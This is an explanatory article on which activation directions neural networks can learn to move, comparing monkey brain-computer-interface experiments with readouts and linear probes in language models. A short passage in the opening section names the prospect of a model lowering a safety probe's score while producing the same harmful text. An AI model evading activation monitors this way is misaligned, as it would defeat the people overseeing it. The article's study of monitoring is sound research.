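# Limits on which activation directions a neural network can learn to steer itself along

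## Activation directions, readouts and what it means to steer along one

Biological and artificial neural networks both work through the joint activity of many simple units. A researcher can record that activity and compute a single number from it while the network is running. In a brain-computer interface, which lets a brain control a machine directly, the number might set the speed of a cursor on a screen. In a language model, it might measure how closely the model's internal state resembles its state when it writes something deceptive. A network that receives the number as feedback can sometimes learn to move it. Monkeys learn this within hours for some ways of computing the number but make little progress with others, and language models also learn to move some of these numbers more easily than others. Neuroscientists have studied the reasons in motor cortex for decades, and other researchers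 have more recently studied the same question in language models. Both groups use the same geometry to describe the problem.

### Vectors, directions and readouts

The activity of n neurons, or of the n units in one layer of a model, at one moment is a list of n numbers, the activation vector h = (h₁, …, hₙ). Each possible list is a point in a space with one axis per unit. In *Neural constraints on learning*, Sadtler, Quick and colleagues (2014) recorded 85–91 "neural units" in the motor cortex of monkeys, where a unit means all the spikes that one electrode detected. They counted each unit's spikes in windows of 45 milliseconds, so each window gave one vector of about 90 numbers.

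A language model breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes each token through a stack of layers. Every layer adds its result to a running total called the residual stream, so each token has a vector, or list of numbers, at every layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, an openly available model from Meta, that vector has 4,096 entries. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes these vectors as opaque to a human reader, which is one reason to compute something simpler from them.

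The simplest thing to compute is a weighted sum. A direction w is a vector of length one in the same space, so it gives each unit a weight, and the readout along it is the dot product

s = w·h = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ.

If w has all its weight on one neuron, s is that neuron's activity. If w has weight on many neurons, s measures how strongly a pattern of activity across them is present. When the activity changes by a vector δ, the readout s changes by w·δ, which is the length of δ times the cosine of the angle between δ and w. A change of length 1 along w raises s by 1. A change of the same length at 60° to w raises s by 0.5, and one at a right angle to w leaves s unchanged.

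A cursor decoder needs two readouts, one for horizontal velocity and one for vertical velocity. Sadtler and colleagues used a decoder that added a weighted sum of the current spike counts to a carry-over from the previous moment's velocity.

A linear probe is a readout with a detection threshold. Its score is s = w·h + b, where b is a fixed offset, and any score above the threshold counts as a detection. Researchers get w and b by recording activations on labelled examples, say harmful and harmless requests, and fitting the weights that best separate the two. The fitted w need not have length one, but rescaling w, b and the threshold by the same positive factor doesn't change which activations are detected. Tsatsos (2026) points out in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* that, by this formula, moving h perpendicular to w doesn't change the score.

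The linear probes in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) average w·h over all the tokens of a prompt, add b, squash the result into a value between 0 and 1, and compare it with a threshold. The score still depends only on the average activation's projection onto w, because the average of the projections is the projection of the average, and squashing preserves order. The paper also includes nonlinear probes, which have no single w. At any given activation vector, though, a smooth nonlinear probe has a direction in which its score rises fastest, and for small movements that direction can be treated as w.

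A network steers itself along w when it raises or lowers s as a task requires, given feedback on s or an instruction about it. In work on language models, by contrast, "steering" usually means that an experimenter adds a multiple of some vector to the activations, which moves the readout by construction, whatever the direction. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) reports that steering along random directions or single neurons can change a model's behaviour effectively if the steering strength varies with the context. A network that steers itself cannot set its activations directly and is limited to the activity that its inputs and connections can produce.

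### Covariance, principal components and the intrinsic manifold

Neurons share inputs and excite or inhibit one another, so some combinations of activity occur constantly and others almost never. The covariance matrix C describes how pairs of units vary together. Its entry Cᵢⱼ is the average, over many moments, of unit i's deviation from its own mean multiplied by unit j's deviation from its own. The entry is positive if the two units tend to rise and fall together and negative if one tends to rise as the other falls. The variance of any readout with weights w is wᵀCw.

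The first principal component is the direction w for which that variance is largest. Each later component is the direction of largest variance at right angles to all the earlier ones. These components are the eigenvectors of C, and the eigenvalues are the variances along them. *The geometry of cognition* (Bayones, Narain and Rossi-Pool, 2026), a review of such methods, gives the equations. Often a few components account for most of the variance, so the activity stays close to a flat subspace with far fewer dimensions than there are neurons.

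Neuroscientists who work on brain-computer interfaces call the subspace of shared activity the intrinsic manifold. Sadtler and colleagues estimated it with factor analysis, which models each unit's activity as a weighted sum of a few common factors plus noise specific to that unit. Unlike principal component analysis, a related method, it separates this noise from the shared activity. They used ten dimensions every day. They later found that the best-fitting number varied from 4 to 16 between days and averaged just under ten, and they made no claim about the "true" dimensionality of motor cortex. A readout is within-manifold if its directions lie inside this subspace and outside-manifold otherwise.

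"Manifold" is used loosely here, because the structure is flat. Bayones and colleagues would reserve the term for structure that recurs across sessions or animals, has a shape that linear methods miss, and demonstrably constrains what the population does. The monkey experiments test whether the flat structure constrains the population.

In language models, too, a few directions can account for much of the variance in activations. *Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems* (2026) reports that 30 principal components account for 40–90% of the variability in models roughly 5,000 units wide. In Pythia-160M, a small research model, one component accounts for more than 90% of the variance in layers 3 to 7, according to *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). The top component accounts for under 5% in the same layers of untrained copies,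 so training creates the concentration.

Directions that barely vary can matter a great deal to a language model's output, so a subspace that captures most of the variance can leave out directions the model needs. *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) tested this on GPT-2, where 2 of 768 dimensions carry 90% of the variance after one of the early layers. Keeping only the top 8 dimensions in the middle layers preserved about 95% of the variance but raised perplexity to 3,441, roughly equivalent to picking the next token evenly from 3,441 candidates. With 256 dimensions and 99.9% of the variance, perplexity was still 145. A variance-based manifold is therefore a less reliable guide in a language model than in motor cortex.

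### A worked example with three neurons

Suppose a network has three neurons, and its connections keep neuron 3 silent. Activity then always has the form (h₁, h₂, 0), and the intrinsic manifold is the plane of neurons 1 and 2.

Suppose this network receives feedback on the readout w = (0.6, 0, 0.8). If all three neurons were free to change, the smallest change in activity that raises s by 1 would be one unit along w, but that requires neuron 3 to fire. Inside the plane, neuron 3 is silent and s = 0.6h₁, so neuron 1 has to rise by 1/0.6 ≈ 1.67. Changing neuron 2 has no effect on s. The network can still move the readout, but it needs a change of 1.67 units instead of 1.

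If w = (0, 0, 1), the readout is zero everywhere in the plane, so practice with the available activity can't change it. The readout can change only if activity leaves the plane, which here requires changing the connections so that neuron 3 can fire.

In general, let p be the projection of w onto the subspace, the part of w that lies inside it. For any movement δ within the subspace, w·δ equals p·δ, which is at most the length of p times the length of δ. Raising the readout by 1 therefore requires a movement of length at least 1/|p|. For the two readouts above, |p| is 0.6 and 0. For a direction that lies wholly in the plane, such as (0.6, 0.8, 0), |p| is 1, and restricting movement to the plane doesn't increase the length required.

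The same is true of a probe. Suppose its weights are w = (0.6, 0, 0.8), its offset is −2.5, its threshold is zero and the current activity is (5, 1, 0). The score is 3 − 2.5 = 0.5, which counts as a detection. The network must lower neuron 1 by a little over 0.83 to bring the score below the threshold.

Real populations seldom contain a silent neuron, and the plane is usually tilted relative to the neuron axes. Sadtler and colleagues explain their experiment with a sketch of three neurons, in which neurons 1 and 3 rise together because they share an input. Suppose these two were locked together perfectly and neuron 2 were independent. A readout of neuron 3 alone could then move, but each unit of increase would also raise neuron 1 by one unit, so the activity would move a total distance of 1.41. A readout of the difference between neurons 1 and 3 could not move at all, and looking at neurons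 one at a time would not reveal this limit, because each of the two still varies freely.

### How much of a random direction lies inside

A direction picked without regard to the manifold will usually lie mostly outside it. If w is drawn at random from all unit vectors in n dimensions, its squared entries add up to 1 and no axis is special, so each squared entry averages 1/n. A random direction is still random after a rotation, so we can rotate the coordinates until the first k axes span the subspace of interest. The squared length of w's projection onto that subspace is then the sum of its first k squared entries, which averages k/n, so the length is about √(k/n). *Lecture Notes on Randomized Linear Algebra* (2016) gives essentially this argument.

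For 90 neurons and a ten-dimensional manifold, k/n is 0.11 and the typical length of a random readout's projection onto the manifold is about 0.33, so moving that readout takes about three times as large a change in activity as moving one inside the manifold. For 4,096 units and an illustrative subspace of 100 dimensions, the length is about 0.16 and the change must be a little over six times as large. In the larger case, the length is similar for almost every random direction. By a bound in *Elementary Proof of Johnson and Lindenstrauss*, the chance that the squared length falls below half its average is less than one in 15,000. With ten dimensions out of 90, the length varies more, and values from 0.25 to 0.4 are common. Two small subspaces chosen at random in a space of about 4,000 dimensions are also nearly orthogonal. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice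 Questions* (2025) puts the average angle between them at about 88.7° in a model of that size.

These figures are a baseline and may not predict the result for any particular probe. Researchers fit probes to activations that differ between two kinds of text, so a probe's direction probably leans towards directions in which the activations vary. Distance is also a crude measure of difficulty. A shift of three units is small along a direction where activity routinely varies by ten units, but large where it varies by a tenth of a unit, so experimenters often express shifts in standard deviations of the readout. The choice of scale matters especially in language models, where, as Tsatsos notes, a few coordinates with very large values can dominate a raw comparison of two directions.

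### Three ways a model's readout can move

A language model produces one token at a time, and each token becomes part of its input, so it can move a readout by writing different text. Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control of Their Internal Activations*, describe a task where a model can do this. The researchers averaged the residual stream over a sentence, projected the average onto a chosen direction, and labelled the sentence 1 if the result was above the median and 0 if it was below. They then showed a model examples of labelled sentences and asked it to write a new one that would get a given label. If the direction tracks morality, a sentence about helping a stranger may get the requested label, because the words themselves evoke the right activity.

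The model can also process the same text differently. In another version of the task, the fixed-text test, Ji-An and colleagues supplied the sentence themselves, drawing it from a dataset without regard to the label they had asked for. The model could not choose its words, so any effect of the instruction on the readout had to come from internal processing. Attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens, makes this possible because it allows an instruction near the start of a prompt to alter the vector at every later token. The human counterpart is a neurofeedback session in which someone keeps looking at a picture of a frightening spider and tries to lower a fear score by imagining a friendlier spider.

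Both of these leave the model unchanged. When *its weights change*, the same text in the same prompt can produce different activity, and directions that were out of reach may become reachable. Ordinary further training shifts the geometry a good deal. Tsatsos compared four base models with successors trained from them and found that the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had turned by 17° to 35°. That training wasn't aimed at a probe, and under distillation (training on a stronger model's outputs) directions unrelated to safety turned by comparable amounts. The old probes still worked. On the prompt set that supplied their training examples, the probability that a random unsafe prompt outscored a random safe one changed by between −0.011 and +0.027. This is largely because a direction that has turned by 30° still has a projection of 0.87 on the old one. *Do Activation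 Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) nonetheless treats the survival of a frozen probe as something to test after each update, because the probe was fitted to the geometry of one version of the model.

The routes also differ in speed. New processing can show up in a single pass through the network and new text within a sentence, while the time needed to change the weights depends on the number of training steps. Ji-An and colleagues compare the weight change to the lasting changes in synapses that can accompany hours or days of practice in an animal.

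This matters for safety because developers now use probes as monitors. Kramár and colleagues' findings informed the misuse probes running in Google's public Gemini models, and *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) describes Anthropic's use of linear probes alongside other classifiers. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) argues that reading activations directly is becoming more urgent as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. A model that could lower a probe's score while producing the same harmful text would evade such a monitor.

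For any direction, we can ask which of these routes will move the readout, how far, and how fast. A first guess, based on the geometry, is that readouts inside the intrinsic manifold should be easier to learn than readouts outside it. Sadtler and colleagues tested this guess in two monkeys trained to move a cursor.

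## Which cursor mappings monkeys learn within hours

Sadtler and colleagues changed the decoder partway through a session and measured how well the monkey regained control of the cursor. The monkeys usually recovered much of their skill when the new decoder was within-manifold, but little when it was outside-manifold.

### How a session ran

The two monkeys, J and L, sat with their arms loosely restrained. A 96-electrode array recorded from the arm area of each animal's motor cortex. On each trial a target appeared at one of eight positions around a circle, and the monkey earned a drop of juice if it moved the cursor from the centre to the target within 7.5 seconds.

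Each day began with 80 calibration trials. In some the monkey controlled the cursor, and in others it watched the cursor travel to the target by itself. Either way, the researchers could pair the recorded activity with the movement the monkey presumably intended, and they used the pairs to fit a decoder with two stages. Factor analysis reduced the spike counts to the values of ten factors, each a pattern of units that rise and fall together. A Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a changing quantity from noisy measurements, then converted the factors into horizontal and vertical velocity. The whole decoder is

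vₜ = M₁vₜ₋₁ + M₂uₜ, with M₂ = KSB.

Here vₜ is the cursor's velocity and uₜ is the list of spike counts, each rescaled using that unit's mean and spread. B computes the ten factors from the counts, S puts the factors on a common scale, and K sets how strongly and in which direction each factor moves the cursor. M₁ carries over the previous velocity. The two rows of M₂ are the decoder's two readout directions, up to a scale factor.

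The researchers called this decoder the intuitive mapping. The monkeys reached nearly every target with it, taking about a second each. After 400 trials for monkey J or 250 for monkey L, the software switched, without a pause or signal, to a new mapping. The new mapping lasted 600 trials for monkey J or 400 for monkey L, and then the intuitive mapping returned for 200 more.

### What the two kinds of switch alter

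To make a within-manifold mapping, the researchers shuffled the ten factors before they entered the Kalman filter, so that M₂ became KPSB, where P is the shuffle. Each factor still combines the same units in the same proportions, but it now pushes the cursor the way another factor did. To make an outside-manifold mapping, they shuffled the units before the factor analysis, so that M₂ became KSBQ, where Q is the shuffle of units. Each factor still pushes the cursor as before, but the decoder applies one unit's weights to another unit's spikes, so its combinations of units no longer match the ones the circuit tends to produce.

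A circuit of four units shows the difference. Suppose units 1 and 2 always fire equally, as do units 3 and 4, and the cursor's rightward velocity is (u₁ + u₂) − (u₃ + u₄). Swapping the two pairs gives (u₃ + u₄) − (u₁ + u₂), which reverses the cursor. The animal can recover by producing its old "left" activity whenever it wants to go right. Swapping units 2 and 3 instead gives (u₁ + u₃) − (u₂ + u₄), which is zero as long as each pair fires equally, so the animal can move the cursor only by making the units within a pair fire unequally.

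The switches in the experiment were milder than this. The researchers considered all 3,628,800 orderings of the ten factors as within-manifold candidates. For monkey J's outside-manifold candidates, they drew six million random shuffles each session. They calculated how each candidate would move the cursor if the monkey's activity stayed the same, and kept only those that would send it off course by a moderate angle, typically between 20° and 44°, and at a moderate speed. The outside-manifold mappings therefore lay partly inside the manifold, and the monkeys' old activity still moved the cursor from the first trial.

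### Measuring the amount of learning

A monkey can improve by reaching more targets or by reaching them sooner, so Sadtler and colleagues combined the two in one score. They divided the trials into blocks of 50 and computed the success rate and the average time to reach the target in each block. They then standardised both measures to make their units comparable, so that performance in each block is a point in a plane.

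Let P₀ be the average performance with the intuitive mapping, P₁ the performance in the first block after the switch, and Pⱼ the performance in a later block. Full recovery would be the vector F = P₀ − P₁, and the recovery achieved by block j is Rⱼ = Pⱼ − P₁. The amount of learning is the length of Rⱼ's projection onto F, as a fraction of F's own length:

amount of learning = (Rⱼ·F) / (F·F).

The session's score is the highest value in any block. Zero means no improvement and 1 means a return to the original level.

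Suppose a monkey's standardised success rate and time are (1, −1) before the switch and (−2, 3) just after it. Full recovery would be a change of (3, −4). If the monkey's best later block is at (0, 1), it has changed by (2, −2). The dot product of the two changes is 6 + 8 = 14, and dividing it by the squared length of the full recovery vector, 5² = 25, gives a score of 0.56. This score lies between the two thirds of its lost success rate that the monkey has regained and the half of the increase in time that it has reversed.

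Using the monkey's best block slightly overstates how much it learned, because chance alone can lift performance in one block above the first. This bias affects both kinds of mapping, so it can't easily explain a difference between them.

### What the monkeys learned

The analysis covered 28 within-manifold and 39 outside-manifold sessions from monkey J, and 14 and 15 from monkey L. Both monkeys learned more in the within-manifold sessions. If the two kinds of mapping were equally learnable, a difference this large would have a probability below one in a million for monkey J and below one in a thousand for monkey L.

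The result doesn't depend on the combined score. Times to reach the target improved significantly more under within-manifold mappings in both monkeys. Success rates also improved significantly more in monkey J, but in monkey L the difference was not significant (P = 0.088). The researchers discarded sessions in which a monkey attempted fewer than 100 trials with the new mapping. For monkey J, this removed 9 outside-manifold sessions and only 2 within-manifold sessions. If the monkey stopped because it was making no progress, excluding them probably made the gap between the two kinds of mapping look smaller than it was.

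Restoring the intuitive mapping also tested whether the monkeys had adapted. An animal that has adapted to a new mapping should briefly perform worse when the old one returns, as people do when they take off distorting goggles. Monkey J's performance dropped significantly more after within-manifold sessions than after outside-manifold ones. Monkey L's difference was in the same direction but not significant.

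Neither monkey got better at learning new mappings of either kind as the study went on. The gap between the two kinds was there in the earliest sessions and remained after months of practice with altered decoders. But each session used a different shuffle, so these results don't show what would happen if a monkey practised one outside-manifold mapping for many days.

### Five rival explanations

Outside-manifold mappings might have been harder for some reason unrelated to the manifold. Sadtler and colleagues examined five possibilities.

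The researchers found no significant difference between the two kinds of mapping in the initial drop in performance, which is the length of F in the formula above. This is evidence against the obvious explanation that one kind was harder to use from the start.

The distance between the old and new readout directions is also unlikely to explain why one kind of mapping was harder to learn. A decoder's two readouts span a plane in the space of activation vectors, and the average angles between the old and new planes were similar for both kinds of mapping, ranging from about 40° to 80°. Rotating the cursor's movements on the screen would have left the plane unchanged and given an angle of zero, so the monkeys faced something more complicated than a rotated screen.

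Another possibility concerns individual units. Each unit has a preferred direction, the direction of cursor movement for which it fires most, and learning usually changes it. Perhaps outside-manifold mappings demanded larger changes. To find out, the researchers calculated the smallest change in activity that would restore the original cursor velocity for each target. If M₂ is the old mapping, M₂′ the new one and u the old activity, that change is

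Δu = M₂′ᵀ(M₂′M₂′ᵀ)⁻¹(M₂ − M₂′)u.

They then calculated how far each unit's preferred direction would have to turn, and found that the two kinds of mapping required similar turns. The calculation assumes that every unit can change independently of the others, which may not be true in a real circuit. If it were true, the outside-manifold mappings would have been about as easy to learn as the within-manifold ones. This suggests that the difficulty lay in changing how the units fire together.

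The P values for these three properties in two monkeys ranged from 0.11 to 0.93. That doesn't prove the mappings were equal, particularly for monkey L, which had only 29 sessions. But any remaining mismatch was too small to detect, while the gap in learning it would have to explain was easy to detect.

The size of the search was a more serious problem for monkey J. Its within-manifold mappings varied within ten dimensions, while its outside-manifold mappings shuffled 39 units on average and so varied within about 39. An animal learning by trial and error would have had far more to explore. For monkey L, the researchers sorted the most active units into ten groups of equal size and shuffled whole groups, so there were exactly as many possible outside-manifold mappings as within-manifold ones. Monkey L still learned the within-manifold mappings better, so the size of the search can't explain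 its results, though it could have contributed to monkey J's.

Finally, a marker on the hand showed that the monkeys' hands barely moved in either condition, so they are unlikely to have used arm movements to gain control in only one.

### How far the result reaches

The two categories predict the average amount of learning much better than the outcome of any one session. Scores varied widely within each category, and the monkeys learned a few outside-manifold mappings readily. The properties in the previous section explained some of this variation, but differently in each animal. When the initial drop in performance was larger, monkey J learned more, while monkey L learned less if the mapping was outside-manifold. Sadtler and colleagues speculate that hard mappings motivated monkey J and frustrated monkey L. Only monkey L learned less when the angle between the old and new planes was larger,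 and the required changes in preferred direction didn't predict learning in either monkey. In later models, controllability explains part of the remaining variation.

Errors in estimating the manifold could also explain some exceptions. Using ten dimensions every day did little harm to the fit, since the ten-dimensional model was within one standard error of the best one on 78 of 88 days. But moving a cursor to eight targets is a simple task, and a richer one might have revealed more patterns that the circuit can produce, so some mappings that the researchers classed as outside-manifold may really have been inside. Such errors would mix easy and hard mappings, which would shrink the measured difference between the two categories rather than create it.

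The researchers also re-estimated the manifold each morning from a few minutes of activity. They showed that the patterns a monkey produces at the start of a day predict which decoders it can learn later that day. Bayones and colleagues think such experiments establish a stable subspace with stable dynamics inside it, which is necessary but not sufficient for a manifold in their stricter sense.

A monkey had at most a few hundred trials with each new mapping. Sadtler and colleagues expected that monkeys might learn outside-manifold mappings with several days of practice, and researchers later found that monkeys can produce new activity patterns with longer training.

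The University of Pittsburgh's *A Pittsburgh discovery about learning comes full circle* (2026) describes an experiment in which volunteers in an MRI scanner steered an avatar through a virtual environment with their brain activity. They adapted quickly when a new mapping stayed inside the intrinsic manifold and made little progress when it didn't. The researchers, at Yale and the Université de Montréal, estimated the manifold with a data-diffusion process, according to *Accelerated learning of a noninvasive human brain-computer interface via manifold geometry*. Two monkeys had shown the same pattern in earlier work that used different methods to record brain activity and find the manifold.

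### What changes in the brain during quick learning

We can't tell from behaviour alone how the monkeys learned the within-manifold mappings. They might have produced new combinations of the ten factors or reused existing ones for different purposes. To find out, Golub, Sadtler and colleagues (2018), in *Learning by neural reassociation*, analysed recordings from monkeys J and L and a third monkey, N. They used 48 within-manifold sessions in which both success rate and speed had improved significantly, so their findings describe successful quick learning.

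Even in these sessions, the recovery was incomplete. In one of them, monkey J reached every target with the intuitive mapping, taking 0.88 seconds on average. Just after the switch to the new mapping, it reached 18% of the targets and took 3.73 seconds. At its best with the new mapping, it again reached every target but took 1.88 seconds.

Golub and colleagues compared three main strategies. Suppose there are only two factors, z₁ and z₂, and the cursor's rightward velocity is 2z₁ − z₂. Before the switch, the monkey's activity includes every combination of z₁ from −3 to 3 and z₂ from −1 to 1. Its fastest rightward pattern is (3, −1), which gives a velocity of 7. The switch swaps the factors, so the velocity becomes −z₁ + 2z₂, and the same pattern now moves the cursor left at a speed of 5.

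- **Reassociation.** The monkey keeps its existing set of patterns, or repertoire, and uses them for different movements. To go right it now produces (−3, 1), which used to take the cursor left.
- **Rescaling.** The monkey enlarges its activity along any factor whose push has weakened and reduces it along any factor whose push has grown, so that each factor regains its former influence.
- **Realignment.** The monkey produces whatever patterns work best with the new mapping, including ones it has never produced before. In this example the best way to gain speed is to extend the range of z₂, and the table supposes that firing rates allow it to reach 3.

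| Strategy | Range of z₁ | Range of z₂ | Top rightward speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the switch | −3 to 3 | −1 to 1 | 7 |
| Reassociation | −3 to 3 | −1 to 1 | 5 |
| Rescaling | −6 to 6 | −0.5 to 0.5 | 7 |
| Realignment | −3 to 3 | −3 to 3 | 9 |

All three strategies stay inside the manifold and improve control, but only reassociation leaves the repertoire unchanged. For each session, Golub and colleagues calculated the activity that each strategy would produce, using only the new mapping and the recordings from before the switch. They kept each unit's predicted spike counts within the range already recorded for that unit, so that no strategy could fail merely because it required impossible firing rates. For reassociation, they took the monkey's average activity for movements in 120 directions, three degrees apart, and found which of these patterns would move the cursor fastest towards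 each target under the new mapping.

They then measured how far the monkeys' activity after learning was from the old repertoire. For each new pattern, they found the distance to its fifth-nearest neighbour among the old patterns, divided it by the typical fifth-nearest-neighbour distance within the old patterns, and subtracted 1. A value near 0 means that the new pattern is about as close to the old patterns as they are to one another, and a value of 1 means that it is about twice as far away. The measured values were close to 0 and did not differ significantly from the predictions of reassociation (P = 0.55). Rescaling and realignment both predicted much larger values.

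The variance of the activity also supported neither realignment nor rescaling. Realignment should increase variance along the directions that the new mapping reads, and rescaling should increase it along the directions that the old mapping read. Neither variance changed significantly. Whether a factor's variance rose or fell also did not depend on whether the switch had strengthened or weakened that factor's effect on the cursor.

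Reassociation also explains why the monkeys did not fully recover. A fixed repertoire may contain no pattern that pushes the cursor quickly in some direction under the new mapping, just as the top speed in the example falls from 7 to 5. The monkeys' times to reach the targets matched the predictions of reassociation (P = 0.46). Realignment would have made the monkeys considerably faster, and rescaling would have made them slightly faster. They improved mostly by aiming better, while the cursor's moment-to-moment speed changed little. So even for a readout inside the manifold, how far existing activity extends along that readout limits quick learning.

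The monkeys might still have realigned partially, or they might have dropped the patterns that no longer suited a movement and kept the rest, which Golub and colleagues call subselection. Moving the activity about 15% of the way to full realignment would have been enough to account for the monkeys' performance, and a shift that small might barely show in the repertoire as a whole. To test both possibilities, the researchers looked at the activity for each movement separately. Partial realignment predicts that the set of patterns for each movement shifts only slightly, and subselection predicts that it shrinks. In the recordings, these sets moved substantially and took in patterns that the monkey had previously used for other movements, as reassociation predicts. The data differed from both alternatives with P values below 10⁻¹⁰.

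The repertoire changed a little. In sessions where the monkeys improved more, the variance along the new mapping tended to grow slightly more, which suggests some realignment. The trend was significant in monkey N, borderline in monkey J and not significant in monkey L. Comparing the ten factors cannot detect activity that left the manifold, so Golub and colleagues also checked how much of the variance the original manifold still explained. That share was at least 90% of its pre-learning value in 33 of the 48 sessions and at least 74% in 47, so most of the activity stayed in the manifold, though some may have left it.

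In *Set in one's thoughts*, a commentary on the study, Galgali and Mante accept that nobody can completely rule out that the monkeys might have changed their repertoire if they had tried harder. But they point out that, among the many possible ways to reassign old patterns, the monkeys chose those that gave the most accurate movements, which is hard to explain by a lack of effort. Golub and colleagues also found that the repertoire changed no more in sessions where old patterns suited the new mapping poorly than in other sessions, even though the monkey had more to gain from new patterns. Long training on intuitive mappings doesn't seem to have made the repertoire harder to change either. Monkey J had used such mappings for 19 months before these experiments and the other two monkeys for less than three months, yet all three learned by reassociation.

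Galgali and Mante suggest that reassociation is quick because it may only require changing the inputs to motor cortex, while realignment would require new dynamics within it. *Frontal and parietal planning signals encode adapted motor commands* fits this idea. It finds that when monkeys learn to control a cursor whose movements the experimenters have rotated, the adapted commands appear in the signals of areas that plan movements. Galgali and Mante also note that many older experiments found individual neurons changing their activity in a variety of ways during learning. It isn't clear how those changes fit with the nearly fixed repertoire seen in the population results.

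## How animals and people learn to control single neurons

Many of those older experiments used operant conditioning of neurons, in which the experimenter picks one neuron and rewards the animal when that neuron fires faster or slower. Animals often learned this within minutes. Sakellaridi and colleagues (2019) cite such experiments to support the view that individual neurons can learn entirely new patterns of activity. These experiments are mostly compatible with the finding that monkeys reuse old patterns and struggle with readouts outside the manifold, despite appearing to contradict it, because raising a neuron's rate is a different task from raising it while its neighbours stay still.

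### How experimenters condition a neuron

The experimenter first isolates the spikes of one neuron and records its usual firing rate, then sets a criterion, such as a rate well above the average. The animal gets food or juice each time the neuron reaches the criterion, and a click, light or meter usually shows the animal how fast the neuron is firing. To check that the reward caused any change, the experimenter can withdraw it and see whether the rate falls back (extinction), or start rewarding the opposite change (reversal). A rate that had only drifted upwards, perhaps because the animal was more alert, would be unlikely to follow these switches.

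In *Operant conditioning of cortical unit activity*, Fetz (1969) used this method on neurons in the motor cortex of monkeys. *Volitional enhancement of firing synchrony and oscillation by neuronal operant conditioning* (Sakurai, Song and colleagues, 2014) describes Fetz's schedule for one neuron. It included periods with neither food nor clicks, a period when the highest firing rates earned food pellets, a period with a click for every spike but no food, and one with both food and clicks. After several training sessions, the monkeys could raise the firing rates of newly isolated neurons by 50 to 500 percent.

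Fetz and Baker (1973) gave monkeys a meter to watch as feedback. Kerr, Grayden and colleagues (2014) describe this kind of feedback in *Coexistence of Reward and Unsupervised Learning During the Operant Conditioning*. Each spike from the neuron added to a signal that decayed over time, and when the signal reached a threshold, the monkey got food and the signal reset. To reward low firing rates, the experimenters made spikes subtract from the signal and artificial pulses add to it.

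In Fetz and Baker's experiment, monkeys learned to move a neuron's firing rate in the rewarded direction within a few minutes, according to *A Learning Theory for Reward-Modulated Spike-Timing-Dependent Plasticity with Application to Biofeedback* (Legenstein, Pecevski and Maass, 2008), which simulates the experiment. Adjacent neurons tended to change in the same direction, but the monkeys could also drive two neurons in opposite directions when rewarded for it, even with some pairs no more than a few hundred micrometres apart.

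### Ruling out movement

A monkey might control a motor cortex neuron by tensing its arm. Fetz and Finocchio (1971), in *Operant Conditioning of Specific Patterns of Neural and Muscular Activity*, tested this by recording neurons together with four arm muscles, the main flexors and extensors of the elbow and wrist. Their equipment computed a weighted sum of the neuron's spikes and the muscles' electrical activity, smoothed it over 50 to 100 milliseconds, and delivered juice when the result crossed a threshold. This was a readout in the sense used above, except that some of its inputs came from muscles. They could change the weights to reward the neuron's activity alone or to penalise muscle activity as well.

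They followed one neuron for eight hours. It normally fired just before the monkey bent its elbow. They locked the arm in a cast and rewarded bursts from the neuron regardless of muscle activity. Every burst then came with some muscle activity, and activity in the biceps peaked about 70 milliseconds after the neuron's. Next they rewarded bursts only when the muscles were quiet, tightening this rule as the monkey improved. After about 15 minutes, with roughly 100 rewarded and 100 unrewarded attempts, the monkey repeatedly produced bursts with no measurable activity in any of the four muscles. In five other neurons, the same training cut muscle activity by 80 to 100 percent with little or no reduction in the bursts.

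The opposite separation was harder. When the monkey was rewarded for contracting its biceps while the neuron stayed quiet, it made much stronger contractions, but the neuron's activity had fallen by only 10 percent after 25 minutes. The researchers suggest that the monkey was tired or no longer thirsty, since it had already earned about 3,000 rewards over seven hours. They tried this separation with only one neuron, so the result is weak evidence that silencing a neuron is harder than exciting it.

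These results show that control does not require the recorded muscles to contract, though other muscles might have been active. Sakurai and colleagues discuss a further objection, based on experiments in which Wyler and colleagues cut nerve pathways between monkeys' brains and muscles. The cuts disrupted conditioning, which suggested that the monkeys had been controlling their neurons through sensations from their moving bodies. Sakurai and colleagues reply that such damage can kill neurons or reorganise circuits, and that several studies of intact animals found conditioning without specific movements or muscle activity.

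### Success rates and neighbouring neurons in rodents

*Operant conditioning of motor cortex neurons reveals neuron-subtype-specific responses* (Garcia-Garcia, Marquez-Chin and Popovic, 2020) reports frequent failures in an experiment that conditioned 57 motor cortex neurons in nine rats. Each neuron usually got a single session of 20 trials, which lasted about 11 minutes. A light grew brighter as the neuron fired faster, and the rat earned a chocolate-flavoured pellet when the rate stayed at least two standard deviations above its baseline for 750 milliseconds. Average firing and reward rates rose after about five minutes, but only 27 of the 57 neurons fired significantly faster in the second half of the session than in the first. The researchers excluded sessions in which the rat didn't finish all 20 trials, so the true failure rate may have been higher.

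The successful neurons fired at lower rates in control sessions with the light but no pellets, or with pellets but no light. The light or the expectation of food alone therefore can't easily explain the increase, although these controls lasted only three minutes each. Movement could still explain it, because the rats were free to move and the researchers tracked neither their movements nor their muscle activity. However, the researchers saw no obvious behaviour that would drive the neurons.

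The researchers argue that a stereotyped paw movement would have excited all the nearby neurons, but of the 512 neurons they recorded, only 94 besides the rewarded ones became active around the time of the reward, and most of those became active after it. This comparison is biased towards the rewarded neuron. The pellet arrived only when that neuron was firing fast, so averaging activity around the reward will show a peak in it whatever caused the firing. When the researchers lined up the recordings with the beep that began each trial, rewarded neurons and their neighbours responded to a similar extent.

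Rats can also learn to hold a neuron's firing rate within limits. *Bidirectional control of a one-dimensional robotic actuator by operant conditioning* (Arduin, Frégnac and colleagues, 2014) showed this by using the firing rate to control a water bottle on a rail. A high rate moved the bottle one way, a low rate moved it back, and an intermediate rate held it still. To drink for most of a ten-second trial, the rat had to bring the bottle to its mouth and keep it there. In one session, the bottle was within reach for 66% of the trial time, compared with 35% in simulations that used the same neural activity with its timing shuffled.

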